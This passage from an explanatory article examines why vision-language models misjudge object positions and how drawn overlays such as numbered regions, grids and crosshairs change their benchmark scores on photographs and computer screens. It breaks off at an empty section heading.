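# Drawn marks, grids and crosshairs as aids to vision-language models that misjudge where things are

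## How a vision-language model locates things, and what drawing on the image can change

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and answers in text. Examples include OpenAI's GPT models, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude. People use these models to describe photographs, read documents, operate software through its screen and, increasingly, direct robots. Much of this work depends on localization, which means saying where an object is in an image or in the space the image shows. Models are often worse at localization than at recognizing objects. A model may correctly list everything on a kitchen counter but give the wrong position for the mug.

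One way to help a model that misjudges where things are is to have software draw on the image before the model receives it. The software might number every object, or add a lettered grid or a crosshair. The whole drawing is called an overlay, and each element in it (one number, one dot, one line) is a mark. Overlays are a type of scaffold, an aid that developers build around an unchanged model to make a task easier. Set-of-Mark prompting, a well-known example from 2023, puts numbers on the regions of an image, and Anthropic has since tried a crosshair on a robot's camera view. An overlay can improve a model's score for several reasons, some of which have little to do with vision, and telling them apart takes some knowledge of how the model turns an image into an answer.

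### From pixels to text

A photograph of a kitchen counter, 640 pixels wide and 426 high, shows a blue mug near the left edge and a small red mug near the right. A user asks a vision-language model where the red mug is. Most current models have three components, as Pantazopoulos and Özyiğit explain in *Towards Understanding Visual Grounding in Vision-Language Models* (2025): a vision encoder, a connector and a language model. The encoder cuts the image into square patches, typically 14 to 32 pixels on a side, and computes a long list of numbers that summarises the content of each patch. The connector converts these lists into visual tokens, which have the same format the language model uses for words. The language model processes the visual tokens in one sequence with the text tokens of the question, each of which is a word or a piece of one, and writes its answer token by token.

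According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude converts each block of 28 × 28 pixels into one visual token, so an image uses ⌈width/28⌉ × ⌈height/28⌉ tokens, with each division rounded up. The kitchen photograph becomes 23 × 16, or 368, tokens, and the language model gets all its information about the photograph from them.

Detail can go missing before any of this starts, because providers limit the tokens per image and shrink whatever exceeds the limit. OpenAI's *Image input token and cost calculator* gives the case of a 6,000 × 6,000 pixel image, which makes 35,344 patches at full size and 2,500 after resizing. OpenAI recommends the smaller setting only for tasks that need neither the original resolution nor precise image coordinates. Shi, Gan and Jiang (2026), in *Why VLMs Miss Small Objects, and When Zooming In Is Safe*, express the damage as a single ratio:

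S = ms/t

Here m is the side of the object in the original image, s the factor by which the image shrinks, and t the side of a patch, so S is the number of tokens that the object spans in each direction. Their example is a drawing of 11,236 × 7,698 pixels whose symbols measure 74 pixels. Shrinking the drawing to fit into 2,500 tokens, each 32 pixels on a side, leaves a symbol about 13 pixels wide, so S is 0.40. The smallest S at which a model still works varies a good deal and is lower for newer models. With the same number of tokens per image, Gemini 3.8 needed an S of 0.76 to find 90% of the targets with 90% of its reports correct, while Gemini 4 needs 0.29.

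The next difficulty is that a language model works on a sequence, while an image is two-dimensional. Software reads the grid of patches row by row. *Grounding Isn't Knowing* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the number of the patch in row r and column c as i = rW + c, where W is the number of patches in a row. In a grid 24 patches wide, counting from zero, the patch in row 5 and column 7 is number 127. The patch to its right is 128, but the patch directly below is 151. The last patch of one row comes just before the first patch of the next, although they are at opposite edges of the picture. Designers therefore add position encoding. LLaVA-1.5, an older open model, learns a separate vector for each slot in the grid; Qwen2.5-VL makes the interaction between two tokens depend on the horizontal and vertical distance between them.

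Some of this information is lost along the way. Many encoders are trained to match whole images to captions, a task that depends mostly on content and little on layout. In *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision-Language Models*, Schaumlöffel, Vilas and Roig (2026) trained a simple classifier at every layer to recover each patch's grid position from its vector. The classifiers succeeded in the early layers of the encoder and mostly failed by the last ones. They worked again inside the language model, performing best around layer 12 in the smaller LLaVA model and layer 7 in InternVL3.5. The four corners of the image stayed recognisable throughout, and the language model appears to use them to work out where each row of patches ends. *Grounding-Aware Token Pruning* (2025) reports the same decline in the encoder and concludes that the language model must rely on its own numbering of the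 tokens.

*The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports experiments on rows of coloured squares in which swapping the encoder's output between images changed the models' answers. The changes suggest that the encoder forms representations of both absolute position and order, except in a Gemma model on vertical arrangements. This may still be compatible with the earlier findings, because an encoder could blur the exact grid position of each patch while keeping the rough placement of a few objects, though none of these experiments tests that directly.

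The connector can also lose information about the image. Some connectors merge each 2 × 2 block of patches into one token, and others compress much more. In *Lost in Embeddings*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2025) tried to reconstruct the encoder's vectors from the connector's output, patch by patch, and found that the areas with the highest loss predicted where models do poorly on visual questions. *Do VLMs Need Vision Transformers?* (2026) offers two hypotheses for why localization sometimes collapses even though the encoder's features seem to hold the layout: the connector fails to pass the layout on, or the language model receives it but cannot use it.

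Rahmanzadehgervi, Bolton and colleagues (2024) point out in *Vision language models are blind* that the encoder typically finishes processing the image before the model uses the question, so the question can't affect which details the encoder keeps. A drawn mark, unlike a written instruction, is part of the image the encoder processes, so drawing might have effects that rewording the question cannot.

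### Two coordinate systems

Last comes the readout, the step in which the model expresses what it has registered as a word, a label or a pair of numbers. Numbers come in two systems. Pixel coordinates count positions in the actual image. Normalized coordinates use a fixed scale, usually 0 to 999 or 0 to 1000, whatever the size of the image. For an image of width W and height H the conversion to the 1000-point scale is

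x′ = 1000x/W, y′ = 1000y/H

*What Looks Like a Capability Limit in Vision-Language Models* (Frontera Del Valle, 2026) gives prompts for a photograph the same size as the one of the kitchen. The middle of its right-hand side is (533, 213) in pixels and (833, 500) in normalized coordinates. A program that reads the normalized pair as pixels will look for a point outside the picture, an error that somebody will probably notice. The opposite mistake is harder to notice, because (533, 213) read as normalized coordinates lands at pixel (341, 91), a plausible spot near the top of the photograph where there is no mug.

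Developers use different coordinate systems. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, documents a scale of 0 to 1000 for its Nova models and leaves the rescaling to the user. Claude uses pixel coordinates but resizes images first, so Anthropic's *Coordinates and bounding boxes* explains how to match its coordinates to the original image. Shi and colleagues placed a single black dot in an image of 1,600 × 1,000 pixels and asked for its centre. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave coordinates for a resized copy of 1,389 × 868 pixels. After conversion, its answers were within about 2 pixels of the true centre. Without conversion, they would have been off by about 13% of the dot's distance from the top-left corner. When the researchers asked Gemini 4 for pixel coordinates, it used pixels in some answers and normalized coordinates in others.

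### Three ways to misplace a mug

If the model puts the red mug in the wrong place, the error may be a missed object, meaning that the model never detected the mug. The mug is small and covers only a fraction of a token, so the model guesses its position from the rest of the scene, for example by placing it near a kettle, where mugs usually stand.

Alternatively, the model registers two mugs and two colours but attaches the red to the wrong mug, and sends the user to the left end of the counter. Attaching a property or a place to the wrong object is a binding error. Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues found a similar error when they drew a red oval around one letter of a word. Four leading models of 2024 could read the word and recognise the oval perfectly when each appeared alone, but when the two appeared together they named the wrong letter about one time in five. The researchers suspected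 that the models' vision was blurred, since the letters are close together, so these mistakes may not be binding errors.

The model may also locate the right mug correctly but report its position wrongly. It may use the other coordinate system, give coordinates for the resized copy of the image, or choose option 3 instead of option 6. This is a readout error, and the dot experiment is a pure example.

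All three can produce the same wrong answer, but they need different remedies. A missed object needs more pixels, but more pixels may not fix a readout error, which needs a better way for the model to give its answer. One error can also lead to another. Schaumlöffel and colleagues found that disabling the parts of the language model that matter most for identifying an object also badly damaged its ability to locate the object, which suggests that these models identify an object before they locate it.

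Correct answers are also ambiguous evidence of how exactly a model locates things. Grounding, which means tying a word or an answer to the right part of the image, can be rough or exact. Liu and colleagues replaced the tokens that covered an object with a neutral average, then put two kinds of question to Qwen2.5-VL. Its success at drawing a box around the object fell from 85% to 20%, but its accuracy on whether the object was left of, right of, in front of or behind another fell only from 96% to 95%. The surroundings evidently held enough information about the layout to answer the second kind of question. The images were simple, with two main objects, and crowded scenes may give different results. Still, a better score on "left or right?" after adding an overlay is weak evidence that a model now locates things more exactly.

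### What an overlay supplies

Overlays differ in what they add to the picture, and in how much of the job they leave to the model.

| What it supplies | Example | Where the content comes from | What the model still has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names for regions | A number on each object | Usually a separate segmentation program, which divides the image into regions | Pick the right region and read its number |
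| A frame for reading coordinates | A lettered grid, or rulers along the edges | A fixed rule that ignores the scene | Find the object and read the nearest label |
| An aiming reference | A crosshair at the centre of a camera's view | The geometry of the camera or the robot | Judge where the object lies relative to the crosshair |
| Measurements from another sensor | Distances from a depth sensor, a compass heading | Hardware other than the camera | Connect the right reading to the right object |

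With named regions, a segmentation program does much of the localization before the model starts. It outlines the regions, and the model only chooses among them. If the program overlooks the red mug, the mug gets no number, so the model can't choose it. Pantazopoulos and Özyiğit add that the method depends heavily on how well the model reads text inside images.

A result from information theory sharpens the distinction. Let Y be the true positions of the objects, X the original image, R(X) the resized version that the model receives, and η any drawing that software makes on that version without looking at anything else. Shi and colleagues prove that

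I(Y; η(R(X))) ≤ I(Y; R(X))

where I stands for mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. In words, a grid or a set of dots on the image as sent adds no information about where the objects are, and it may remove some by covering them up. It can still help, since a model with limited computing power may extract more from a picture in a more convenient form. Marks that software computes from the full-size original are another matter, because they can carry over detail that the resizing threw away. The inequality does not cover a depth reading at all, because the reading comes from the scene by a route other than the image.

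### Fix or mask

An overlay can raise a score in four ways. It can improve how the model encodes the scene, so that the encoding now captures the red mug. It can make the readout easier, by letting the model answer "C2" when it would have gotten a pair of numbers wrong. It can supply the answer from another source, such as a segmentation program or a depth sensor. Or it can raise the score without fixing the error, for instance by offering a short list of numbered options that makes a lucky guess more likely.

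An overlay is a fix if it removes the error at the step where it arose, whether in the encoding or in the readout. It is a mask if the error remains but no longer shows in the score. Getting the answer from another source is a substitution. This can be excellent engineering, because a robot with a working depth sensor doesn't need to estimate distance from an image. The answer is then as reliable as the sensor, but the substitution becomes a mask when someone treats the score as evidence about the model's own vision.

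Four tests help to separate these cases. The simplest is to remove the marks and repeat the question on the same photograph. The drop in accuracy measures how much the overlay helped, but not how. Asking for the location in plain words as well can help explain this. If the model gives a wrong coordinate on the clean photograph but correctly answers "at the right-hand end of the counter", it had already registered the rough position, and the overlay probably helped it report that position.

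Another test is to move or mirror the marks while leaving the scene unchanged. If the experimenter reverses the order of the grid's letters, the red mug stays where it is but its label changes. A model that uses the grid as a frame of reference will give the new label. If it repeats the old one, it did not get its answer by reading the grid. With a crosshair, the experimenter can move the cross off the mug and ask the model whether the cross is still on it.

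Wrong labels go further, because they set two sources of the answer against each other. Frontera Del Valle does this in the text of the question. Each option pairs a coordinate with the name of a different place, so that the centre of the image, (320, 213), carries the name "middle-left". Every coordinate and every name still appears once, and no pair is correct. An answer can then follow the coordinate, the name or neither. He defines the readership of a coordinate system as

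ρ = P(the answer follows the coordinate, given that the two disagree) / (1/K)

where K is the number of options. With nine options, a model that follows the coordinate a third of the time has a readership of 3, and a value of 1 means that it does no better than chance. The same logic applies to labels on the image itself: print a false distance beside the mug and see whether the model repeats it. The measure has a weakness that Frontera Del Valle acknowledges. A low value can mean that the model barely reads the coordinates, or that the competing name pulls unusually hard.

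Finally, experimenters can try the model on new, unmarked images. For an unchanged model, this shows how much of the original error returns without the marks, since an overlay helps only while the drawing software is working and switched on. The test matters more for models that developers have trained on marked images. Such training might improve localization in general, or only when the marks are present, and scores on marked images cannot show which has happened. The first three tests all concern mark dependence, which is how far an answer changes when the marks disappear, move or carry different labels while the scene stays the same. A model that reads a grid properly must change its label when the grid changes, so high mark dependence is not a fault in itself. The new answer should still point to the red mug when it is translated back into a place in the photograph.

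## Numbered marks on segmented regions: Set-of-Mark prompting

In autumn 2023 GPT-4V, then OpenAI's newest vision-language model, could describe a photograph in detail but struggled to give accurate coordinates for a dog in it. *Set-of-Mark Prompting Unleashes Extraordinary Visual Grounding in GPT-4V* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) proposed using software to print numbers on the image, so that the model could answer with one of those numbers instead of coordinates. Earlier researchers had drawn red circles or highlights to direct a model to one object or a few, but a model can't write those marks in its answer as easily as it can write a number.

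### Placing the numbers

A segmentation program first splits the image into K regions. It stores each region as a mask, a grid the size of the image with a 1 for every pixel inside the region and a 0 for every pixel outside. Yang and colleagues assembled several such programs, including MaskDINO and Segment Anything (SAM), because some uses require whole objects and others require parts.

The obvious place for a number is the centre of its region, but this fails when one region surrounds another. Suppose that a round cake 100 pixels across sits in the middle of a plate 200 pixels across. The centre of the plate lies on the cake, so both numbers would land on the same spot. The algorithm avoids this by working from the smallest region to the largest. It numbers the cake first. When it reaches the plate, it removes every pixel that belongs to a smaller region, which leaves a rim 50 pixels wide.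 A procedure called a distance transform then computes how far each remaining pixel is from the nearest edge, and the number goes where this distance is greatest. On the plate, that is halfway across the rim, 25 pixels from either edge. In symbols, with r₁ as the smallest region,

r′ₖ = rₖ \ (r₁ ∪ … ∪ rₖ₋₁)

cₖ = the point x in r′ₖ that maximises d(x, edge of r′ₖ)

where r′ₖ is what remains of region k, d is distance and cₖ is the position of the number. If a region is so small that the number would hide it, the software shifts the number slightly to one side.

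The user can then ask a question that doesn't mention the numbers, or one that does, such as whether the fruit in 3 can go into the bowl in 2. The software records which number belongs to which mask. When the model answers "6", the software returns the exact outline of mask 6, so the model doesn't have to produce it.

### Choosing instead of measuring

OpenAI did not yet offer an API for GPT-4V, so the researchers tested only about 100 images per task, entering them by hand in ChatGPT and starting a new chat for each question. One task used RefCOCOg, a collection of photographs with phrases that single out one object, such as "the laptop behind the beer bottle". A predicted box counts as correct if the area it shares with the true box is at least half of the area the two boxes cover together (an intersection over union of at least 0.5). GPT-4V scored 25.7% when Yang and colleagues asked it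 for box coordinates and 86.4% when they added marks to the image.

Two specialist programs, Grounding DINO and PolyFormer, had scored 86.1% and 85.8% on the full collection. GPT-4V's sample contained only 177 phrases, giving a standard error of about 2.6 percentage points, so these figures are too imprecise to rank the three. The 61-point gap between GPT-4V's scores with coordinates and with marks is far too large to be chance.

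That gap seems to come largely from GPT-4V's lack of practice in expressing positions as numbers, and poor vision probably explains little of it. The much weaker LLaVA-1.5, whose developers had trained it on data from this kind of task, scored 63.3% with coordinates on the same sample.

The marks also changed the task, from estimating the four numbers of a box to choosing among K ready-made regions. Let p be the probability that the segmentation program outlines the target as a region of its own, and q the probability that the model then picks the right number. Then

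P(success) ≈ p × q

Suppose the segmentation program outlines the red mug on the kitchen counter with probability p = 0.90, and the model then picks the mug's number with probability q = 0.95. The system finds the mug about 86% of the time. A perfect model would raise this to 90%, and a perfect segmentation program would raise it to 95%. A model that ignored the picture and named one of 12 numbers at random would still be right 7.5% of the time, far more often than one that drew a box at random. The product pq is only approximate, since the program can also find an object but outline it badly.

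The RefCOCOg results allow a rough estimate of both factors. Yang and colleagues also scored the outlines by their average intersection over union with the true ones. The average was 75.6 with MaskDINO's masks and 90.1 with the dataset's true masks. With true masks, a right choice scores 100 and a wrong one usually scores close to 0, so q was about 0.90. If GPT-4V chose equally well with both sets of masks, the other factor was about 0.84 (75.6 divided by 90.1), which combines how often MaskDINO found the target with how well it traced it. On this estimate, MaskDINO lowered the score more than GPT-4V did. The researchers add that most failures with true masks came from ambiguous or wrong labels in the dataset.

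In another task, GPT-4V matched phrases from captions to regions in Flickr30K photographs. The candidate boxes came from Grounding DINO, which can also match phrases to boxes by itself. GPT-4V chose correctly for 89.2% of the phrases, and Grounding DINO alone managed 90.5% on the same sample, so the marks mainly let GPT-4V report locations that Grounding DINO had already found. GPT-4V contributed much more to recognition. Given true outlines from the ADE20K dataset, it named 63.4% of the regions correctly, against 23.4% for OpenSeeD, a specialist program that received the true boxes. Set-of-Mark therefore deals with bad localization mostly by replacing the model's own locations with a segmentation program's and letting the model refer to them by mark, which is useful wherever the segmentation program is good.

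### Models that could not read the marks

A model that reads numbered marks well can still be confused by them. In one photograph, a person and their backpack were each numbered, and the backpack's number sat on the person's upper body. When asked for the person's number, GPT-4V gave the backpack's. This looks like a binding error caused by the overlay. Numbered marks are also confusing on images that already contain numbers, such as a page of arithmetic, as are letters on a screenshot of a document. Yang and colleagues left it to users to choose a suitable kind of mark.

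The researchers also tried two open models, LLaVA-1.5 and MiniGPT-v2, and found that both could hardly interpret the marks. They guessed that GPT-4V did better because it was larger or had learned from labelled figures and charts in scientific papers, but they had no access to its training data.

Yan, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *List Items One by One*, looked for the cause in LLaVA-1.5, whose training data is public. To use marks, a model must read the numbers, recognise the objects, and connect each number with its object. LLaVA-1.5 seemed capable of the first two, since its attention (the weighting that determines which parts of the input influence each word) fell on both the numbers and the objects they labelled. But when the researchers asked it to list the numbered objects in a picture of a bird, it wrote a general caption. For a picture of a vase with seven marks, it listed more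 than seven items, mostly repeating the vase.

A possible explanation is that the model had seen almost no marked images in training. The researchers trained a classifier to detect such images, ran it over two training sets of more than half a million images each, and checked the 2,000 most likely candidates from each set by eye. They found 12 marked images in one set and 86 in the other.

To give models the practice they lacked, researchers used a segmentation program to number the objects in ordinary photographs and had GPT-4V describe each object in numerical order. After training on 10,000 such lists, LLaVA-1.5 listed marked objects more accurately than GPT-4V did without special training. Going from 50,000 to 100,000 examples added little, so repairing the failure of 2023 took relatively little training data.

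Training on marked images also improved results on unmarked ones. Yan and colleagues added 30,000 marked examples to LLaVA-1.5's usual training and tested it without marks on seven general benchmarks. All seven scores rose, mostly by small amounts. The smaller version of the model went from 64.8% to 67.0% on SEED-Bench, a set of multiple-choice questions about images. Better descriptions seem to account for part of the improvement. In the larger version, adding 20,000 detailed captions of similar, unmarked photographs raised the SEED-Bench score from 68.2% to 69.3%, while adding the marked examples raised it to 69.6%. On POPE, which tests whether a model reports objects that are not there, the captions did not raise the score and the marked examples raised it by about half a point. None of the seven benchmarks measures how exactly a model locates objects, so the gains could reflect better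 recognition rather than better localization.

### Arrows between the marks

*Graph-of-Mark* (Frisoni, Molfetta and colleagues, 2026) adds arrows between marked objects, with labels such as "above" or "in front of", to show how the objects relate, which numbers alone do not. Three detection programs find the objects, a segmentation program outlines them, and another program estimates depth from the photograph. The software then applies simple rules to work out the relations. For example, if the centre of an oven is at (300, 260) and the centre of a potted plant is at (360, 120), the plant is 60 pixels to the right of the oven and 140 pixels above it. Because the vertical distance is larger and exceeds a margin of 20 pixels, the software labels the relation "above". It keeps only the objects that the question mentions and their neighbours, with at most three relations for each object.

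The researchers tested three open models of 4 to 11 billion parameters. On VQAv1, a set of open-ended questions about photographs, Qwen2.5-VL answered 77.7% correctly with the plain image and 82.5% with labelled arrows. With ordinary Set-of-Mark numbers, its accuracy fell to 65.4%. The numbers probably didn't cause the drop, because coloured regions without numbers gave 65.2%. Part of Graph-of-Mark's advantage may come from drawing fewer marks. In one example from Frisoni and colleagues, the potted plant is number 16 in the Set-of-Mark image and number 4 in the Graph-of-Mark image. They also found that accuracy peaked with 3 to 10 objects and 4 to 16 relations marked, and fell when more were added.

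For Qwen2.5-VL, most of the gain came from the arrows' labels. Unlabelled arrows left its accuracy at about 78%, hardly better than with the plain image, and the researchers report that models ignored the direction of these arrows. But with numbered objects, Gemma 3, the smallest of the three models, improved from 64.3% on the plain image to 71.5% with unlabelled arrows and 71.2% with labelled ones. Where labels do help, they do more of the model's task than the marks in Set-of-Mark do. If the question is "Is the potted plant below the oven?", the overlay can print the answer on the image, and that answer is as reliable as the detectors and the rule about centres. Writing the same relations into the text of the question helped Gemma 3 less, by up to 10 points, so drawing them had some additional benefit.

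### Numbered boxes on web pages and desktops

Set-of-Mark spread quickly to agents, programs in which a model operates a browser or computer by clicking and typing. These agents usually get the regions from the software on the screen. A web page has a machine-readable description of its elements, and many applications provide an accessibility tree, which is a structured list of buttons, fields and text for tools such as screen readers. The agent's software draws a numbered box around each element, and the model gives the number of the one it wants to click.

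Early results were mixed. In *VisualWebArena* (2024), a collection of tasks on web pages, boxes raised GPT-4V's success rate from 15.05% to 16.37%. *GPT-4V(ision) is a Generalist Web Agent, if Grounded* (Zheng, Gou and colleagues, 2024) compared boxes directly with a text list. In its agent, SeeAct, GPT-4V first described the next action in words, and a ranking program picked 50 elements that might be the target. GPT-4V then chose from these candidates, which were presented in groups, either as numbered boxes on the screenshot or as a multiple-choice list in text. On three sets of 30 tasks, it completed 20.3%, 13.9% and 23.7% of the steps correctly with boxes, and 39.1%, 32.7% and 42.0% with the text list. When people carried out the actions GPT-4V had described, the figures were 61.9%, 65.0% and 62.1%.

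GPT-4V therefore often described the right element but then chose the wrong number. The text list had the added advantage of including each element's wording. Still, the result shows that a short list of options can help much more as text than as marks drawn on the image.

Zheng and colleagues examined 100 cases in which GPT-4V described the right action but gave the wrong number. In 46, it found the right box but gave the label of a neighbouring one. In the other 54, the target had no box. GPT-4V had instructions to answer "NA" in that case, but it reported a box and invented a number. These 54 cases are failures of p that the invented number hides. If that number belongs to another button, the software will click that button with no sign of an error.

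*OSWorld* (2024) tested models on a full desktop, with 369 tasks in ordinary applications such as a spreadsheet and an image editor. The table gives the share of tasks that four models of the time completed.

| Model | Screenshot only | Screenshot and accessibility tree as text | Numbered boxes and element names as text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 5.26% | 12.17% | 11.77% |
| GPT-4o | 5.03% | 11.21% | 4.59% |
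| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 5.40% | 5.10% | 7.79% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 2.42% | 4.41% | 6.72% |

GPT-4V succeeded more than twice as often with boxes and text from the accessibility tree (last column) as with neither (first column). It did slightly better still with the tree and no boxes (middle column), so the gain doesn't show that the boxes helped. GPT-4o's success rate fell by more than half when boxes replaced the tree's coordinates, while Gemini's and Claude's rose by two or three points. The researchers suspect that desktops have too many elements, such as the cells of a spreadsheet, and that the boxes add clutter. Some tasks also require an action at an exact point inside an element, which a box number can't specify.

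### What agents use now

Numbered boxes remained common in 2025. *Programming with Pixels* (2025) gave agents boxes because most vision-language models struggled with raw screenshots, and *Contextual Experience Replay for Self-Improvement of Language Agents* (2025) gave its web agent boxes with matching text. *A Comprehensive Survey of Agents for Computer Use* (2025) already described the method as a workaround for imprecise coordinates, one that would matter less as models improved. In *Agent S2* (2025), which used no boxes, one model described the target in words and a second, specialised model converted the description to pixel coordinates.

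Developers have also used numbered boxes to train models that do not need them. In *Fara-7B* (2025), an agent that was given numbered boxes and an accessibility tree produced recordings of about 145,000 completed web tasks. The developers then replaced each box number in the recordings with the coordinates of the box's centre. If button 14 ran from (600, 300) to (700, 340), "click 14" became a click at (650, 320). The model trained on these recordings clicks by coordinates on plain screenshots. It therefore does not need accessibility trees, which are missing for some pages and on others contain hidden elements that distract the agent. The successor model in *Fara-1.5* (2026) works the same way, and Set-of-Mark agents built on OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3 appear in that paper only for comparison.

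According to *Tactile* (2026), most computer-use agents by then worked mainly from screenshots. The paper argues for going back to the accessibility tree as the first source and using vision where the tree fails. Browsers are a partial exception, since web agents in the *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026) can select an element directly or click at coordinates, although the report's test of locating a control in a screenshot accepts only coordinates as answers.

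The best current models do well without boxes. *Harness Tax for GUI Agents* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 55 OSWorld tasks with 126 combinations of tools, answer formats and histories, none of which draws boxes on the screen. OpenAI's GPT 6 Astra averaged 88.31 out of 100. Other models' scores depended heavily on how they had to write their actions. With one set of tools, which takes normalized coordinates, Qwen3.8 Flash Next scored 81.64 and Kimi K3 scored 32.72. With another, which takes pixel coordinates and has a separate function for each action, Qwen fell to 28.90 and Kimi rose to 87.66.

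## Grids, rulers and dot matrices for reading off coordinates

Unlike numbered regions, a grid doesn't require a program to find the objects first. Software can draw the same lines, dots or rulers on every image, and the model reads an object's position from the nearest label, as a person might with a city map. The grid covers the whole image, so a red mug on a kitchen counter will always have a label nearby, but the model has to find the mug itself.

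### Dots and lines in 2024

Lei, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Scaffolding Coordinates to Promote Vision-Language Coordination in Large Multi-Modal Models*, introduced Scaffold prompting, which overlays a six-by-six grid of dots on each image and labels each dot with its row number, then its column number. The model receives both the plain and the marked image, with instructions to give the nearest dots whenever it mentions an important object. In one example, GPT-4V had to judge whether a bench was to the left of a potted plant, and it answered wrongly with only the plain image. With the dots, it placed the bench between (3, 2) and (6, 4) and the plant between (3, 6) and (6, 6). The bench's column numbers are lower, so GPT-4V correctly concluded that the bench was on the left.

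Across 11 benchmarks with 1,852 questions, GPT-4V averaged 45.7 with a simple prompt, 48.8 with an instruction to think step by step, and 55.3 with the dots. The largest gain, from 51.7% to 75.0%, came on 60 questions about position. Scores also rose from 79% to 86% on a test of whether an object is present, so some of the benefit may come from instructions that make the model go through the picture object by object. The main comparison does not separate the effect of these instructions from the effect of the dots.

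GPT-4V does not seem to have relied on the dots' exact positions. When Lei and colleagues shifted each dot at random, with a standard deviation of a quarter of the gap between neighbouring dots, the gains remained, and they grew on one of three benchmarks. Shifts of this size rarely change the order of the labels, and the order is enough to tell left from right.

The dots can also guide cropping. On questions about small details in high-resolution photographs, GPT-4V answered 21.7% correctly with the plain image and gave no valid answer to 72.2%. With dots, it answered 31.3% correctly and gave no valid answer to 26.2%. When software then cropped the photograph around the coordinates the model had named and asked again, correct answers rose to 45.2% and the share with no valid answer fell to 14.8%. The dots therefore helped mainly by getting GPT-4V to give valid answers more often. Of its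 valid answers, 78% were correct on plain images but only 42% with dots, presumably because it was now attempting harder questions. Cropping raised the share to 53%.

*Grid-Augmented Vision* (Chae, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used an even simpler grid of thin, unlabelled black lines, 30% opaque, that divided the image into nine rows and nine columns. When a model drew boxes around objects in 500 photographs from COCO, a standard collection of everyday scenes, the grid raised the average intersection over union with the true boxes from 0.27 to 0.56. Coarser and finer grids with lines of the same colour and opacity helped less. A 3 × 3 grid gave 0.43, a 20 × 20 grid 0.45 and a 30 × 30 grid 0.37. Opacity had no consistent effect. As the lines of the 9 × 9 grid went from 10% to 100% opaque, the scores were 0.53, 0.56, 0.48, 0.53 and 0.55, so differences of a few hundredths probably mean little.

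A grid without labels leaves the model to count lines, which some models do badly. In *Lost in the Grid*, Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026) tested how accurately Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking could give a cell's row and column on puzzle boards. Grid lines raised its accuracy only from 13.8% to 23.3%, while row and column numbers along the border raised it to 75.4%. Training the model's vision component to read boards raised accuracy to 90.8% without border numbers, so the numbers had made up for a skill the model could learn.

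Unlabelled lines may be more useful on a chart, because its axes are already numbered. In *Spatial Priming Outperforms Semantic Prompting*, Lazarev, Sedov and Galkin (2025) laid a faint 50 × 50 grid over 23 synthetic line graphs and asked Gemini Pro to recover the data. The average error, the gap between the recovered and true values relative to their mean size, fell from 25.5% to 19.5%. The spread of the errors nearly halved, so the grid seems to have prevented some of the worst failures. With only 23 graphs, the size of the gain is uncertain.

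Other researchers have built rulers into their systems. *FormFactory* (2025) describes pixel scales along the edges of form screenshots. In *A Comparative Evaluation of Large Vision-Language Models for 2D Object Detection* (2026), Zhou, Ding and colleagues drew a tick at every tenth of the width and height of driving images, labelled from 0.1 to 0.9 to match the coordinates they asked for. Their main comparison, of ten models with two specialised detectors, uses only images with rulers, so it cannot show how much the rulers helped.

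### Clicking on a screen

Clicking is a strict test of coordinates because a click either lands on the right button or misses it. Li, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *How Auxiliary Reasoning Unleashes GUI Grounding in VLMs*, tested three overlays on screenshots from phones, desktops and web pages. Coordinate Scaffold is an 8 × 8 matrix of dots like Lei and colleagues', but each dot is labelled with its actual pixel coordinates. Axis-Grid adds red lines every 100 pixels and a scale along all four edges. With either overlay, the model answers with a pair of coordinates. Mark-Grid divides the screenshot into 64 cells with a number at the centre of each, and the model answers with cell numbers in two rounds.

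The table gives the percentage of clicks that landed inside the target on ScreenSpot-v2, a set of 1,272 instructions.

| Model | Plain screenshot | Coordinate Scaffold | Axis-Grid | Mark-Grid, two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.72 | 18.75 | 21.88 | 95.20 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.66 | 35.30 | 56.37 | 72.09 |
| GPT-4o | 20.83 | 24.61 | 47.56 | 62.97 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 22.80 | 34.51 | 50.24 | 67.77 |
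| Gemma 3 12B | 7.94 | 15.64 | 25.79 | 33.41 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 4.40 | 11.08 | 13.84 | 22.64 |

All the overlays helped all six models, and Mark-Grid helped most. The best result, 95.20%, is close to the 95.3% scored by UI-Venus-72B, a model trained specifically for this kind of task. Gemini 3.1 Pro's other three scores all correspond to whole numbers out of 128, so they seem to come from a smaller sample, but the gap is far too large for the sample size to matter. The older 9 × 9 grid without labels did not help Gemini 3.1 Pro, which scored 10.9% with it.

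### Picking a cell twice

In the first round of Mark-Grid, the model names the four cells that contain the leftmost, topmost, rightmost and bottommost parts of the target, which may all be the same cell. Software crops the screenshot to the area they span, enlarges the crop until its shorter side measures 512 pixels, and draws a new 8 × 8 grid on it. The model receives this crop and the full screenshot, on which a red box marks the cropped area. It again names four cells, and the software clicks the centre of the area they enclose.

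On a screen of 1,920 × 1,080 pixels, each cell in the first round measures 240 × 135 pixels. Suppose the target is a button 48 pixels wide and 24 high, running from (1230, 560) to (1278, 584). It lies entirely within the cell from (1200, 540) to (1440, 675). A click at the centre of that cell would land at about (1320, 608) and miss the button by 42 pixels horizontally and 24 vertically.

If the crop is this single cell, each new cell covers 240/8 = 30 by 135/8 ≈ 17 pixels of the original screen. The button now spans two columns and two rows of the new grid. The centre of those four cells is about (1260, 574), which is on the button and only 6 pixels from its middle. More generally, if the crop spans a columns and b rows of the first grid, the new cells measure

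30a × 16.9b pixels

A button that straddles a vertical line in the first grid therefore gets cells 60 pixels wide in the second.

A single grid with cells of 30 × 17 pixels would need 64 × 64 = 4,096 labels and cover most of the screen with numbers. Two rounds with an 8 × 8 grid give the same precision with 64 labels at a time. Li and colleagues got their best results with Gemini 2.5 Flash from three rounds with a 5 × 5 grid, which gives cells of about 15 × 9 pixels if the model picks one cell each time. They made the 8 × 8 version their default because it needs one fewer call.

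### Where the gain comes from

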